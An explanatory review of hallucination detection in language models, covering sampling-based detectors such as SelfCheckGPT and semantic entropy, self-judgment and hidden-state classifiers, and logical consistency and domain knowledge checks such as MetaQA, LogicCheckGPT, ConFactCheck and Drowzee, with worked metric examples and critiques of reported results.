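# Logical consistency checks and domain knowledge probes in hallucination detection

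## What does a hallucination detector measure, and why add checks to it?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call a false or unsupported output a hallucination. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, opens with the example of a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to look up precedents and gets cases that do not exist. A hallucination detector estimates how likely a model's output is to be wrong.

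Most detectors are general-purpose and treat a question about case law the same way as one about football. Researchers have tried adding two kinds of check to them. A logical consistency check asks the model several linked questions and tests whether the answers contradict each other. A domain knowledge probe tests an answer against the facts, rules or registries of one field, such as medicine, law or software. What either check can add depends on what the detector already measures.

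### What counts as a hallucination

Broadly defined, a hallucination is an output that is false or that its source does not support. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the text or instructions given to the model. Naming Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia is a factuality hallucination, since the capital is Riyadh. If a model is given a passage on how plastic pollution harms marine life and answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, the answer is a faithfulness hallucination, whether or not the claim about recycling is true.

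*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard test questions from Meta, defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Suppose a model's training data stop in September 2023, and in December 2024 a user asks it where the latest Summer Olympics were held. The model answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had held the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* classes it as a factuality problem and not a hallucination. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects a detector's score, because the score is calculated against labelled answers and the Tokyo answer would get a different label under each definition.

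### Thresholds, and the measures of a good detector

A detector scores each answer, giving higher scores to answers that are more likely to be hallucinations. The operator picks a threshold and flags, withholds or double-checks every answer that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are hallucinations, and the detector flags 25 of the 100:

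| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Correct answer | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations, which is 15/25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, which is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. These figures treat hallucinations as the positive class, meaning the class to be detected. With correct answers as the positive class, the same table gives an F1 of 0.90, and the average over both classes, macro F1, is 0.78. A reader who doesn't know which class a reported F1 treats as positive can badly misread the result.

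Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of answers that are hallucinations, which is 0.20 here. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested their detector on 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people with Wikipedia entries. Human annotators found 73 per cent of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. On a set like that, a detector with the recall and false-alarm rate (10 in 80) from the table above would have a precision of about 0.94, though it would be no better at detecting hallucinations. Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 0.73.

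AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If "flagged" and "not flagged" were the only two scores in the table, the 20 hallucinations and 80 correct answers would form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. The hallucination has the higher score in 15 × 70 = 1,050 of them. Another 500 pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is (1,050 + 250)/1,600 = 0.81. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but a hospital or a law firm cannot use it alone to work out how many of its flags will be false alarms.

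### Agreement between repeated samples

The best-known base detectors prompt the model with the same question many times. SelfCheckGPT relies on the idea that a fact that appeared often in the training data will recur across the answers, while invented details will vary. Manakul and colleagues generated one main answer with GPT-3, then 20 more at a higher randomness setting, and compared each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20.

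SelfCheckGPT compares a sentence with the 20 samples in several ways. One uses a natural language inference model, a small model that classifies whether one text entails another (the second must be true if the first is), contradicts it, or does neither. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction over the samples. Another asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts a yes as 0 and a no as 1, and takes the average. The language model method scored 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing gets 73.0. The inference model scored 92.5, and the best measure from GPT-3's own word probabilities scored 87.5. SelfCheckGPT needs neither a database nor access to the inside of the model being checked, which explains much of its popularity.

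Semantic entropy turns the same intuition into a single quantity. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the paper that the Oxford blog post accompanies, sample ten answers to a question and sort them by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. In the simpler, "discrete" version the formula is

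SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the sampled answers in group i. The standard version also weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it.

One of their examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. If seven of ten samples name G12C, two name G12D and one names some other protein, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their terms in the sum are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, so the semantic entropy is 0.80 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, because they would form a single group with a share of 1, and ln 1 = 0. It would be ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

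This sum does not depend on which group is right. If seven samples had named G12D and two G12C, the result would still be 0.80, and ten copies of the wrong answer would score 0, so the detector would not flag it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and aim only to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, not errors that the model repeats. The method did well for that purpose, with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. It can also group answers wrongly. When some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Sampling and comparing also take roughly ten times as much computing as a plain answer, by OATML's estimate.

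### Self-judgment and hidden-state classifiers

An approach that needs less computation is to have the model rate its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed the model a question and the answer it had just proposed, offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability it gave to "(A)", which they called P(True). With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50 per cent and was not very informative. It improved when the prompt included examples, and improved again on short answers when the researchers also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before it rated one of them. An inherent difficulty is that the model tends to rate an answer it has just produced as plausible. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, P(True) had an average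 AUROC of 0.698, though it seemed to improve with the size of the model.

Hidden-state classifiers use a language model's internal states instead of the words it writes. As the model processes a text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A small classifier can learn to distinguish the hidden states that go with true statements from those that go with false ones. Many papers call such a classifier a "probe", but it is different from a domain knowledge probe. The usual reference point is SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023 and which *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes in detail. They fed true and false statements to two models, recorded the hidden states at one of five layers, and trained a network with three small layers on five topics at a time, keeping a sixth topic for the test.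 *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a later design that scores every token while the model is still writing and gives each name the highest score among its tokens.

These classifiers need labelled examples and work best on material similar to those examples. Kadavath and colleagues trained a similar classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. After training on trivia, it reached an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia but only 0.606 on a story-completion task. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training set raised the story-completion score to 0.853. Farquhar and colleagues found that a simpler classifier also did worse on datasets it had not trained on.

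### How researchers use these detectors now

Apart from the token-by-token classifier of 2025, the methods above date from 2022 to 2024, and in 2026 they serve mainly as baselines for new methods. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) includes semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and a hidden-state classifier among its six baselines. *LUMOS* (2026) uses SAPLMA, adapted to multiple-choice questions. Some of the newer scores for the old detectors are low. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone, and 0.825 for the best run of a system that uses it as one of 31 features. Both figures come from a benchmark that the BEACON team built.

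*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison of 46 ways of scoring uncertainty, on four datasets and three models. No score was reliable everywhere. The ranking of the 46 scores on one dataset barely predicted their ranking on another (the rank correlation was between 0.09 and 0.13, where 1 means the same order). When Llama 2 13B answered from supplied documents, the best predictor of hallucination was the length of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. All three models are small and date from 2023, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But the results weaken the case for using uncertainty as a proxy for falsehood, as most base detectors do.

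### The two kinds of added check

Repeated sampling compares answers to the same question, P(True) evaluates one answer at a time, and a hidden-state classifier learns whatever pattern separates its training examples. None of these detectors contains a rule relating answers to different questions, not even the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a classifier that was trained only on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. These detectors also don't check answers against facts from the relevant field.

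A logical consistency check looks for contradictions among a model's answers to related questions. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li et al., 2025) cites the question-answering model Macaw, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". At least one of these answers must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about birds. Resampling the last question might never reveal the problem, because a model that answers no all ten times has a semantic entropy of 0.

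A domain knowledge probe supplies facts to check an answer against. For the lawyer with the invented precedents, it could look up each case name from the answer in a register of decided cases and flag any name with no entry. Someone has to build a probe for each field, because a register of court cases can't detect the hallucinations common in other fields. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* that these differ by field: in healthcare they are often faulty clinical references or diagnoses, and in education they are often distorted accounts of how concepts relate.

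Such a check can be tested alone or together with a detector. Manakul and colleagues tested one alone by replacing SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. For the version that questions a language model, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 78.3 to 85.9. For a cruder version, which counts how often each word occurs, it fell from 64.7 to 28.7. Outside knowledge can therefore beat resampling when the comparison method can use it, but the experiment did not test the two together.

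The table of 100 answers shows why that matters. Suppose a register lookup, used alone, catches 8 of the 20 hallucinations, a recall of 0.40 compared with the detector's 0.75. If those 8 include the 5 that the detector missed, flagging every answer that either method flags raises recall to 1, though the lookup may also add false alarms. If the detector had already caught all 8, the lookup catches nothing new. The lookup's stand-alone recall is 0.40 in both cases, and many papers on added checks report only a stand-alone figure.

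## Can linked questions expose a false answer?

A logical consistency check can catch a false answer that the model repeats in every sample, but only if that answer contradicts the model's answers to linked questions. A contradiction doesn't show which answer is false, and a model whose answers all agree may still be wrong. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how often false answers lead to contradictions.

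### The relations that link questions

Most checks use one or more of five relations:

| Relation | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Two wordings of one claim have the same truth value | "Baseball is Japan's most popular sport" and "No sport is more popular in Japan than baseball" |
| Negation | A claim and its denial have opposite truth values | "An albatross is an organism" and "An albatross is not an organism" |
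| Inverse | A relation holds when read from the other end | "Norway lies north of Denmark" and "Denmark lies south of Norway" |
| Implication | If one claim is true, the other must be | "This nail is iron" and "This nail is metal" |
| Transitivity | Two links in a chain produce a third | "Every cardiac surgeon is a surgeon", "Every surgeon is a doctor" and "Every cardiac surgeon is a doctor" |

Some of these relations rule out more combinations of answers than others. Negation forbids two of the four possible pairs of answers to two yes-or-no questions (yes to both and no to both), while implication forbids only a yes to the first with a no to the second. Transitivity involves three questions and forbids one of eight combinations. If a model answered at random, a negation pair would expose it half the time, an implication pair one time in four and a transitivity triple one time in eight,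 so checks that rely on the weaker relations need more questions.

Language models break even the strictest of these rules. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Meta's Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

Work on such contradictions goes back to BeliefBank, a memory that Kassner and colleagues attached to a question-answering model in 2021. It stored the model's answers, and a solver flipped those that contradicted the others. ConCoRD, from Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, used a natural language inference model to find the contradictions. Both systems aimed to repair a set of answers. Later researchers used contradictions to score a single answer for hallucination, and some have built logical rules into a detector's training.

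Several of the newer methods use metamorphic relations, a term from software testing for rules about how an output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check whether a calculator gives the same result for sin(1) and sin(π − 1). If the results differ, the calculator has a fault. Similarly, a tester who doesn't know the most popular sport in Japan can check whether a model accepts both sentences about baseball in the table.

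### Rewording and negating an answer

MetaQA applies equivalence and negation to one answer at a time. Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, use the same language model for every step:

1. The model answers the question in a short, complete sentence.
2. The model writes variants of that sentence. Some are "synonyms", which make the same claim in other words, and some are "antonyms", which deny it.
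3. The model judges each variant separately, without seeing the others, and replies "yes" (it is true), "no" or "not sure".
4. MetaQA converts the replies to scores. A synonym scores 0 for yes and 1 for no, an antonym scores 1 for yes and 0 for no, and "not sure" scores 0.5 for either.

The hallucination score is the average:

S = (sum of the variant scores) / (number of variants)

MetaQA flags the answer if S is at least 0.5. Suppose the model writes five synonyms and five antonyms and judges them as follows:

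| | Replies | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | yes, yes, no, not sure, yes | 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 |
| Antonyms | no, no, yes, no, not sure | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5 |

The score is 3/10, or 0.3, so MetaQA does not flag the answer, even though the model contradicted itself twice and gave two uncertain responses. Two more contradictions would raise the score to 0.5.

In one of the paper's examples, a model said that humans typically use about 10 per cent of their brains, which is a myth. SelfCheckGPT, the sampling method described earlier, gave this answer a hallucination score of only 0.2 because the model kept repeating the myth. But when the model was asked to judge sentences making the same claim, it called them non-factual, and MetaQA gave the answer a score of 0.75.

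In the same example, one of the supposed antonyms, that 90 per cent of the brain is typically unused, mistakenly restates the original claim. The model correctly rejected it, but MetaQA counted the rejection as support for the answer. Yang and colleagues name such double negations as a threat to their results, since a badly written variant can raise or lower the score.

The researchers tested the method on 1,582 questions from three datasets. TruthfulQA supplied 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The researchers added correct answers that were missing from 238 of its entries and called the result TruthfulQA-Enhanced. Another 610 questions came from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts, and 155 came from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B answered the questions. A language model compared their answers with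 the reference answers, and two of the researchers settled the doubtful cases by hand.

The averages over the three datasets, with hallucinations as the positive class, were:

| Model | Precision, SelfCheckGPT | Precision, MetaQA | F1, SelfCheckGPT | F1, MetaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.625 | 0.699 | 0.403 | 0.584 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.654 | 0.615 | 0.455 | 0.644 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.584 | 0.717 | 0.449 | 0.589 |
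| Mistral 7B | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.229 | 0.427 |

MetaQA has the higher F1 on all four models. Yang and colleagues' figures show that its precision is lower on GPT-3.5, although they claim it is higher on all four.

MetaQA's improvement over SelfCheckGPT comes mostly from recall, which remains low. For GPT-4o on TruthfulQA-Enhanced, MetaQA had a precision of 0.739, a recall of 0.459 and an F1 of 0.567, while SelfCheckGPT's F1 was 0.320. GPT-4o hallucinated on about 18 per cent of these questions, or roughly 147 of the 817. At those rates, MetaQA detects about 67 hallucinations, roughly twice SelfCheckGPT's 32, but misses about 80. MetaQA raises about 24 false alarms, compared with about 20 for SelfCheckGPT.

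Results by subject are available only for TruthfulQA, whose questions are sorted into categories. Yang and colleagues compared the six largest: misconceptions, law, health, sociology, "indexical error" (questions about the here and now, such as the current time) and "confusion" (questions that invite a mix-up between similar names). MetaQA did better than SelfCheckGPT in all six, and did best in confusion and law. They describe its performance in those two as extremely good, but in confusion it detected at most 43 per cent of hallucinations, at a precision of 70 per cent. They suspect that MetaQA does well in these two categories because the questions ask for plain facts. If so, the result for law is weak evidence about legal knowledge, which MetaQA has no special means of testing.

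SelfCheckGPT is the only baseline in the study, and it is unclear how well Yang and colleagues set it up. It needs samples that can differ, so it depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Yang and colleagues write that they ran all models at 0.1 in every experiment, which would make most samples nearly identical, but also that SelfCheckGPT performed best at 0.5 in preliminary tests. If the samples in the main comparison were generated at 0.1, part of MetaQA's lead may come from running SelfCheckGPT at an unsuitable temperature.

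A comparison with P(True), in which a model rates its own answer, would also have helped. In the brain example, asking the model whether its original sentence was true might have exposed the myth without any synonyms or antonyms. Yang and colleagues found that results improved with more variants, with diminishing gains, and they settled on ten as a good compromise. The variants therefore seem to add something, but how much they add to one direct question is unknown. With ten variants, MetaQA used 14 to 16 times as many tokens as a plain answer, compared with 18 to 22 times for SelfCheckGPT.

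### From an object to its attributes and back

A vision-language model, which takes an image as well as text, may describe objects that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Closed Loop*, noticed that such a model often gives inconsistent answers about an object it has hallucinated. In their example, a model is shown an image containing a banana and describes a banana on the table and a red apple that isn't there. When asked what is on the table, it names the banana, but when asked what is red, it fails to name the apple.

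Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a model describing a non-existent object must either borrow attributes from something else in the image or invent them. When the model is then asked which object has a borrowed attribute, it names the object that really has it, while an invented attribute matches nothing in the image.

Their detector, LogicCheckGPT, turns this into a test. GPT-3.5 lists the objects in the model's answer. For each object, the vision-language model gives a description, up to three times, until there are at least five attributes. GPT-3.5 rewrites each attribute with the words "the object" in place of the name, so that the next question can't give the answer away. The vision-language model then has to list all the objects in the image that have the attribute. If the original object is on the list, the loop has closed. The score is the closed-loop rate:

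closed-loop rate = (number of closed loops) / (number of attribute questions)

Suppose a model mentions a dining table and calls it wooden, brown, round, large and close to a window. If it names the table in reply to only one of the five attribute questions, the rate is 0.2. LogicCheckGPT treats an object as hallucinated if the rate falls below a threshold, which Wu and colleagues set separately for each of the four models they tested. The table would count as hallucinated for mPLUG-Owl, whose threshold was 0.4, but would just pass for MiniGPT-4, whose threshold was 0.2. GPT-3.5 then removes any flagged object from the answer.

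The main test was POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that usually appear alongside what the image does show, such as a fork in a picture of a plate. Wu and colleagues used 50 images with six questions each, half with the answer yes. The figures below are the percentage of correct answers in this version, first from the model alone and then after correction:

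| Model | Alone | With SelfCheckGPT | With LogicCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 50.67 | 66.67 | 82.00 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.67 | 73.00 | 82.67 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 83.33 | 88.67 | 90.00 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.67 | 87.67 | 89.00 |

The gain shrinks as the models get better, from 31 points for mPLUG-Owl to just over 2 for Qwen-VL-Chat. Without the check, mPLUG-Owl had an accuracy of 50.67 per cent and an F1 of 66.81, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering yes, so changing some of its answers to no could improve its scores a lot. For the two strongest models, LogicCheckGPT's lead over SelfCheckGPT is 1.33 points, or four questions out of 300. On the object existence test in another benchmark, MME, LLaVA-1.5 scored 96.67 per cent with or without the check.

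Wu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and for mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA-1.5 the value they used also did best on POPE. The reported accuracies may therefore be slightly inflated.

Their other experiments give better evidence that the structure of the questions matters. Letting GPT-3.5 question the vision-language model freely for up to five rounds worked less well for most models. When the object was real, GPT-3.5 often moved on to other things in the picture. When the object was imaginary, its questions were too simple to expose the false answer. Asking "What is red?" rather than asking for all the red objects also reduced accuracy, since the model tended to name only the most obvious one. Using more attributes helped up to about five and made little difference after that.

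LogicCheckGPT checks only whether objects exist. If a model describes a yellow banana as green, its answers may still form a closed loop, because the model can answer "the banana" when asked what is green.

### Turning the facts in an answer into questions

Longer answers contain several facts, some of which may be wrong. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a method that tests these facts one at a time. It relies on the implication that if a sentence is true, each fact in it must be the right answer to a question about that fact.

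In one example, a model has written that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. A tagging program picks out three key facts: "Argentina", "World Cup" and the list of years. A small language model trained to write questions produces one for each fact, using the sentence as context. The original model, or a different one, then answers the questions without seeing the sentence. Its answers are Argentina, the FIFA World Cup, and 1978, 1986 and 2022. GPT-4.1 mini compares each answer with the original fact. The country and the competition match and score 0, while the years don't and score 1.

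ConFactCheck then tests the matching facts further. A model gives one next token a much higher probability than the alternatives when it is confident, and more similar probabilities when it is unsure. ConFactCheck therefore uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the probabilities of the five most likely tokens for each regenerated fact could have come from a uniform distribution. If the test can't rule this out, ConFactCheck changes the fact's score from 0 to 1. The sentence's score is the average of its facts' scores. If Argentina and the World Cup both pass, the sentence scores 1/3, and the user can see that the problem lies in the years.

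Gupta and colleagues used three question-answering datasets and the biographies written by GPT-3 on which Manakul and colleagues had tested SelfCheckGPT. For the question-answering sets, a hallucination was an answer that GPT-4.1 mini judged not to match the reference. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Dataset | SelfCheckGPT (prompt version) | ConFactCheck, fact matching only | ConFactCheck, both tests |
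|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| WebQA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3 biographies | 0.92 | not reported | 0.86 |

The full method falls behind SelfCheckGPT on three of the four datasets. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it ties on Natural Questions, leads by 0.02 on HotpotQA and 0.03 on WebQA, and trails by 0.05 on the biographies. These numbers fit Gupta and colleagues' conclusion, that the method runs faster than existing ones and performs on par with them, better than the claim in their abstract that it is more accurate. It made an average of 3.8 model calls per answer and took 9.5 seconds, while SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples and took 13.4 seconds.

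In ConFactCheck, only fact matching is a logical consistency check. The method also tests token probabilities, which measures uncertainty. That test adds 0.04 to 0.10 to the score for Llama 3.1, so fact matching alone is weaker for that model than the full method's results suggest. For Qwen 2.5, the test adds only 0.01 to 0.03.

The scores are also less impressive than they look, because random guessing already gets an area equal to the base rate. Gupta and colleagues give base rates for a separate experiment with three sizes of Phi-3, a model family from Microsoft. The smallest model hallucinated on 65 per cent of the Natural Questions, so random flags would have scored about 0.65, and ConFactCheck scored 0.69. It beat chance by more on WebQA, where it scored 0.63 and the base rate was 49 per cent.

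Choosing the key facts carefully matters little. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the named entities with the same number of randomly chosen words, no score changed by more than 0.02, and one rose. Unclear questions can also produce inconsistent answers. For example, "Who was the building named after?" doesn't identify the building, so the model may give a different answer even though the original was right.

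Another failure case is harder to classify. A model correctly answered a HotpotQA question with the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but added that it was built in 1952, when it was actually built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the answer. This counted as a false alarm because the reference answer covered only the name, but a user who wanted the whole response to be true would probably be glad of the flag.

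### Testing models on facts derived by logic

MetaQA, LogicCheckGPT and ConFactCheck score an answer that a model has just given. The testing tool Drowzee and a benchmark built from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, use logical relations to measure how often a model fails in a particular domain. Both generate questions from stored facts, so they can show that a model is weak on the natural sciences, for example, but they can't check whether the answer a user has just received is true.

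Li, Song and colleagues (2025) describe the extended version of Drowzee in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning*. They collected 1,647,206 facts about 54,483 entities from Wikipedia and Wikidata. Each fact has the form relation(subject, object), which the logic programming language Prolog can process. Drowzee applies rules to derive new facts from these. The inverse rule turns "A follows B" into a statement about how B relates to A, the transitivity rule combines two connected facts into a third, and a symmetry rule swaps subject and object in relations that hold in both directions. Drowzee asks the model about the derived facts, which it is less likely to have memorised.

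Drowzee's negation rule is riskier because it treats any fact missing from the database as false. This works when asking whether the novelist Haruki Murakami has won the Nobel Prize in Literature, since a database is unlikely to omit a Nobel laureate. But it might omit the winner of a minor award, and Drowzee would then count a model's correct answer as a hallucination.

Some questions involve time. In one example, the database records that the cartoon series *Ben 10* ran from 2005 to 2008, and the question is whether it aired within the first to the third year after 2000. Drowzee calculates every year t for which the answer would be yes. The series must have been running in year t + d, for some d from 1 to 3, so t can be no earlier than 2005 − 3 = 2002 and no later than 2008 − 1 = 2007. The year 2000 is outside that range, so the correct answer is no. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 answered yes,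 although it gave the correct dates in its explanation.

Drowzee prompts a model to answer yes, no or "I don't know" and to list the facts behind its answer. It then compares the entities and relations in that list with those in the correct derivation. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. A response that scores below 0.8 counts as a hallucination, even if its yes or no is right. Taken literally, the formula also penalises a correct answer that cites extra true facts. For example, four shared facts out of six would score 0.67. Li and colleagues report that the threshold gave the right result on a sample of 270 responses. "I don't know" counts as correct, so a model could avoid being marked as hallucinating by giving that answer every time.

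The tests covered nine models in nine domains with 7,200 questions, plus 1,800 questions about time. On the main set, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, 24.7 per cent, and Mistral 7B the highest, 59.8 per cent. On the questions about time, the rates ranged from 16.7 per cent for GPT-4 to 39.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. All of these models are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current models.

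Li and colleagues conclude that models are generally weaker in the natural sciences and mathematics, but their figures support this only for the natural sciences. Averaged over the nine models, their rates are highest for the natural sciences, at 42 per cent, while mathematics ranks sixth of the nine domains, at 39 per cent. Technology has the lowest average, at 37 per cent, so the best and worst domains differ by about 6 points, compared with 35 points between the best and worst models. Mathematics was GPT-4's worst domain, at 33 per cent, and GPT-4o's best, at 22 per cent. An operator would therefore have to test a particular model to find out where it is weak.

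The Wikidata benchmark, described by Uceda-Sosa, Chang and colleagues at IBM Research in *Conceptual Diagnostics for Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2025), tests a more basic skill, applying a hierarchy of concepts consistently. They took part of Wikidata's knowledge graph, a store of facts in which entities are nodes and relations are labelled links, for each of eight domains: academic disciplines, dishes, financial products, home appliances, medical occupations, music genres, natural disasters and software. They then deduced further links from those in the graph. For example, if every cardiac surgeon is a surgeon, whatever holds for all surgeons must hold for cardiac surgeons. They also included false links, to which a model should answer no.

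The benchmark covers more than 6,000 links with about 30,000 questions. Most links have a cluster of four questions that differ only in wording. Since a wording that suits one domain can be nonsense in another ("Is every algebra a mathematics?"), the language models themselves proposed the wordings and checked each other's proposals for every domain. A model can respond to a cluster in three ways:

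| Answers to the cluster | Result |
|---|---|
| All the same, and in agreement with the graph | Consistent agreement |
| All the same, but contrary to the graph | Consistent disagreement |
| A mixture of yes and no | Inconsistent |

Uceda-Sosa and colleagues tested models from four families: DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and IBM's own Granite. The models answered about 10 per cent of clusters inconsistently, and neither larger models nor newer versions did much better. Software was among the more reliable domains, and music genres were the least consistent.

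Consistent disagreement was much rarer, at about 2 per cent of clusters overall and under 6 per cent for any model in any domain. In about 85 per cent of these cases the model's answer denied a link in the graph, and in the rest it asserted a link missing from the graph. The error may be in the graph. Wikidata's volunteers disagree on whether country music is the same as folk music or a more specific North American genre, and in the music domain only 100 links accounted for 48.8 per cent of the models' disagreements with the graph. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to find entries to repair. Where the graph is right, though, a consistent disagreement is a model error that rewording the question did not reveal.

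## Which false answers pass a consistency check?

False answers that all follow from the same mistake can agree with each other, just as correct answers do, and so pass a consistency check. Although a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, passing the check doesn't prove that any answer is true.

Suppose a model dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1899, ten years too late, and then answers four linked questions:

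| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tower open before 1895? | No | Yes |
| Did it open in the 1890s? | Yes | No |
| How old was it in 1909? | Ten years | Twenty years |
| Did it open in the nineteenth century? | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four answers are false, but none of the four conflict because they all follow from the year 1899. Asking more questions of this kind would not help. To expose the error, the check must include a question about a fact that the model has right and that rules out 1899, such as the tower being built for the World's Fair of 1889. If the model also dated the fair to 1899, that question would not expose the error either.

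*A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) also points out that many factual hallucinations don't produce the contradictions that some methods search for in a model's output. Most measurements of how often false answers agree with each other come from resampling, so they are only indirect evidence about linked questions.

### Errors that a model repeats in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a false answer a self-consistent error if the model gives it every time. They start with the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable next token. If that answer is wrong according to the reference answer, they sample 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They then use a natural language inference model to test whether all 16 answers entail one another. If they do, the error is self-consistent, and otherwise it is inconsistent.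 Even an error that recurs in 14 of the 15 samples counts as inconsistent.

The researchers counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and science questions (SciQ). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models. The models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

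To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built one test set with only self-consistent errors and another with only inconsistent ones. Both had the same number of errors and of correct answers. These are the AUROCs, averaged over four models and the two datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
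| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state classifier, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy drops from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a self-consistent error has an entropy of 0 and can at best tie with a correct answer. The lower scores of P(True) and the hidden-state classifiers are more informative, because neither method uses the samples that define the two kinds of error. Self-consistent errors seem to be harder to detect even with methods that don't look for disagreement.

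These errors can still be detected, however. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026), which calls them "stubborn", claims that existing methods based on hidden states also "fail fundamentally" on them, but an average AUROC of 0.81 doesn't support so strong a claim.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how common repeated errors are. They asked four models each question three times and counted a hallucination when none of the three answers was right. One model, asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays, answered baseball all three times. For three of the models, at least two of the three answers matched in 59 to 77 per cent of hallucinations, depending on the model and dataset. For the fourth, Dream 7B, the share was only 16 to 30 per cent. These shares would be lower under Tan and colleagues' much stricter standard of 16 matching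 answers out of 16.

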